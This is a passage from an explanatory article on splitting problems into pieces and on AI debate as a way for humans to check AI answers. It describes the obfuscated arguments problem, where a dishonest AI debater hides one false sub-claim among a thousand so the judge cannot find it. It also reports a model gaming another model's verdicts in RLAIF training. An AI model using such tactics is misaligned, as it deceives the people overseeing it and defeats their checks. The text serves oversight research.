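These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 50% of the time when asked directly, splits it correctly 95% of the time and merges the answers correctly 90% of the time. If it solved every piece correctly, its accuracy would be 85.5%. If there are two pieces and it solves each one 80% of the time, its accuracy is about 55%, slightly better than answering directly. If it solves each one 75% of the time, its accuracy is about 48%, so splitting does harm even though both conditions hold.

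The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 70B with a simple task, joining the letters at a given position in each word of a list. The prompts contained examples of splitting and merging from other tasks. The next table gives the success rate for the whole task and the success rate for each kind of operation, averaged over all the operations in a run.

| Words in the list | Splitting | Solving the smallest pieces | Merging | Whole task |
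|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

The model nearly always failed on the longest lists, even though it always found a valid split and the smallest pieces stayed fairly easy. Longer lists need more operations, and merging also got harder, probably because the last merge has to reproduce the whole result no matter how small the pieces were.

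On long lists, splitting still did better than a vote among ordinary chains of thought that used a roughly similar amount of computation. The advantage appeared somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a task that replaced each word with its length and then reversed the list, it appeared between five and seven words.

The model could sometimes recover when a split went wrong. The merging prompt included the original problem and an instruction to fix any mistakes the model noticed. When a piece was missing its data, the model could ignore that piece and try to solve the original problem directly. This recovery depends on giving the model the original problem again, which strict separation would prevent.

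### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Breaking a problem into separate pieces is also supposed to make answers easier to check. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater supports a claim with several sub-claims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this with the disputed sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge follows only one path through an argument that could be far too long to read in full.

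*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way this can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the mistake is.

In their example from formal logic, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claiming both that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two sub-claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

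By choosing suitable statements, the debater can support each sub-claim with two more, so that every true sub-claim rests on two true ones and every false sub-claim rests on one true and one false. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 sub-claims at the bottom of the argument is false. A judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Every sub-claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, and the other says there must be an error somewhere.

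Some splits make the pieces harder to check than the whole. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can easily prove that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To know which claim to dispute, the honest debater would need information about the factors, which are hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect that particular argument to fool a judge, because it looks suspicious. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every problem they had studied. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

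An expert may recognise a bad argument from experience with similar problems but be unable to justify that judgement to a layperson. Barnes explained in the discussion below the post that amplification has a similar weakness. A problem may be split into sub-questions that include some the model can't answer, and it isn't always possible to tell such a tree of sub-questions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

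A checker can go through every step of an argument short enough to write out, as the systems that vote on each puzzle move do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, explains why some arguments are too long for this. An AI system may reach an answer through a short computation that people can't judge, while the version they could judge has too many steps for the system to produce.

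### Replies to the problem

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't do this reliably, so it gains nothing from hiding one.

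Some correct arguments also lose under the new rules. An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only if small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims would not have a large effect on the main claim, a condition the researchers call stability. The rules favour rejecting unstable arguments because they provide no way to tell the true ones from the false ones. The researchers have since corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability. The protection against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

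In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler procedure that covers the same problems and works for every individual question. They illustrate it with a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose the first debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. A paper drawn at random from the list therefore has at least a one in four chance of being wrongly listed, and a few draws will probably expose the lie.

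If the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one could overturn that claim, and the opponent may have to check all 50. The procedure lets the opponent object that an argument is this fragile, and the first debater then loses.

The difference grows when papers depend on further claims of the same kind. With five levels and 99 sub-claims at each, a full check would cover about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. If the opponent has a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, it reaches a false claim at the lowest level about once in 1,024 attempts. With a chance of one in 50, it takes about 312 million attempts. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through verdicts on individual claims.

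A calculation in steps is usually as fragile as the vote of 50 to 49, because one wrong result can make the answer wrong. The calculation has to be short enough for someone to check every step, or its answer needs other evidence.

Experiments with trained models have given mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts with checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

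Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is more encouraging. When researchers trained a single model on another model's verdicts about its mathematics, the verdicts kept getting more favorable, while true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem. The result doesn't show how debaters would handle an obfuscated argument, because they could be able to expose ordinary mistakes but not to find one false claim among a thousand.
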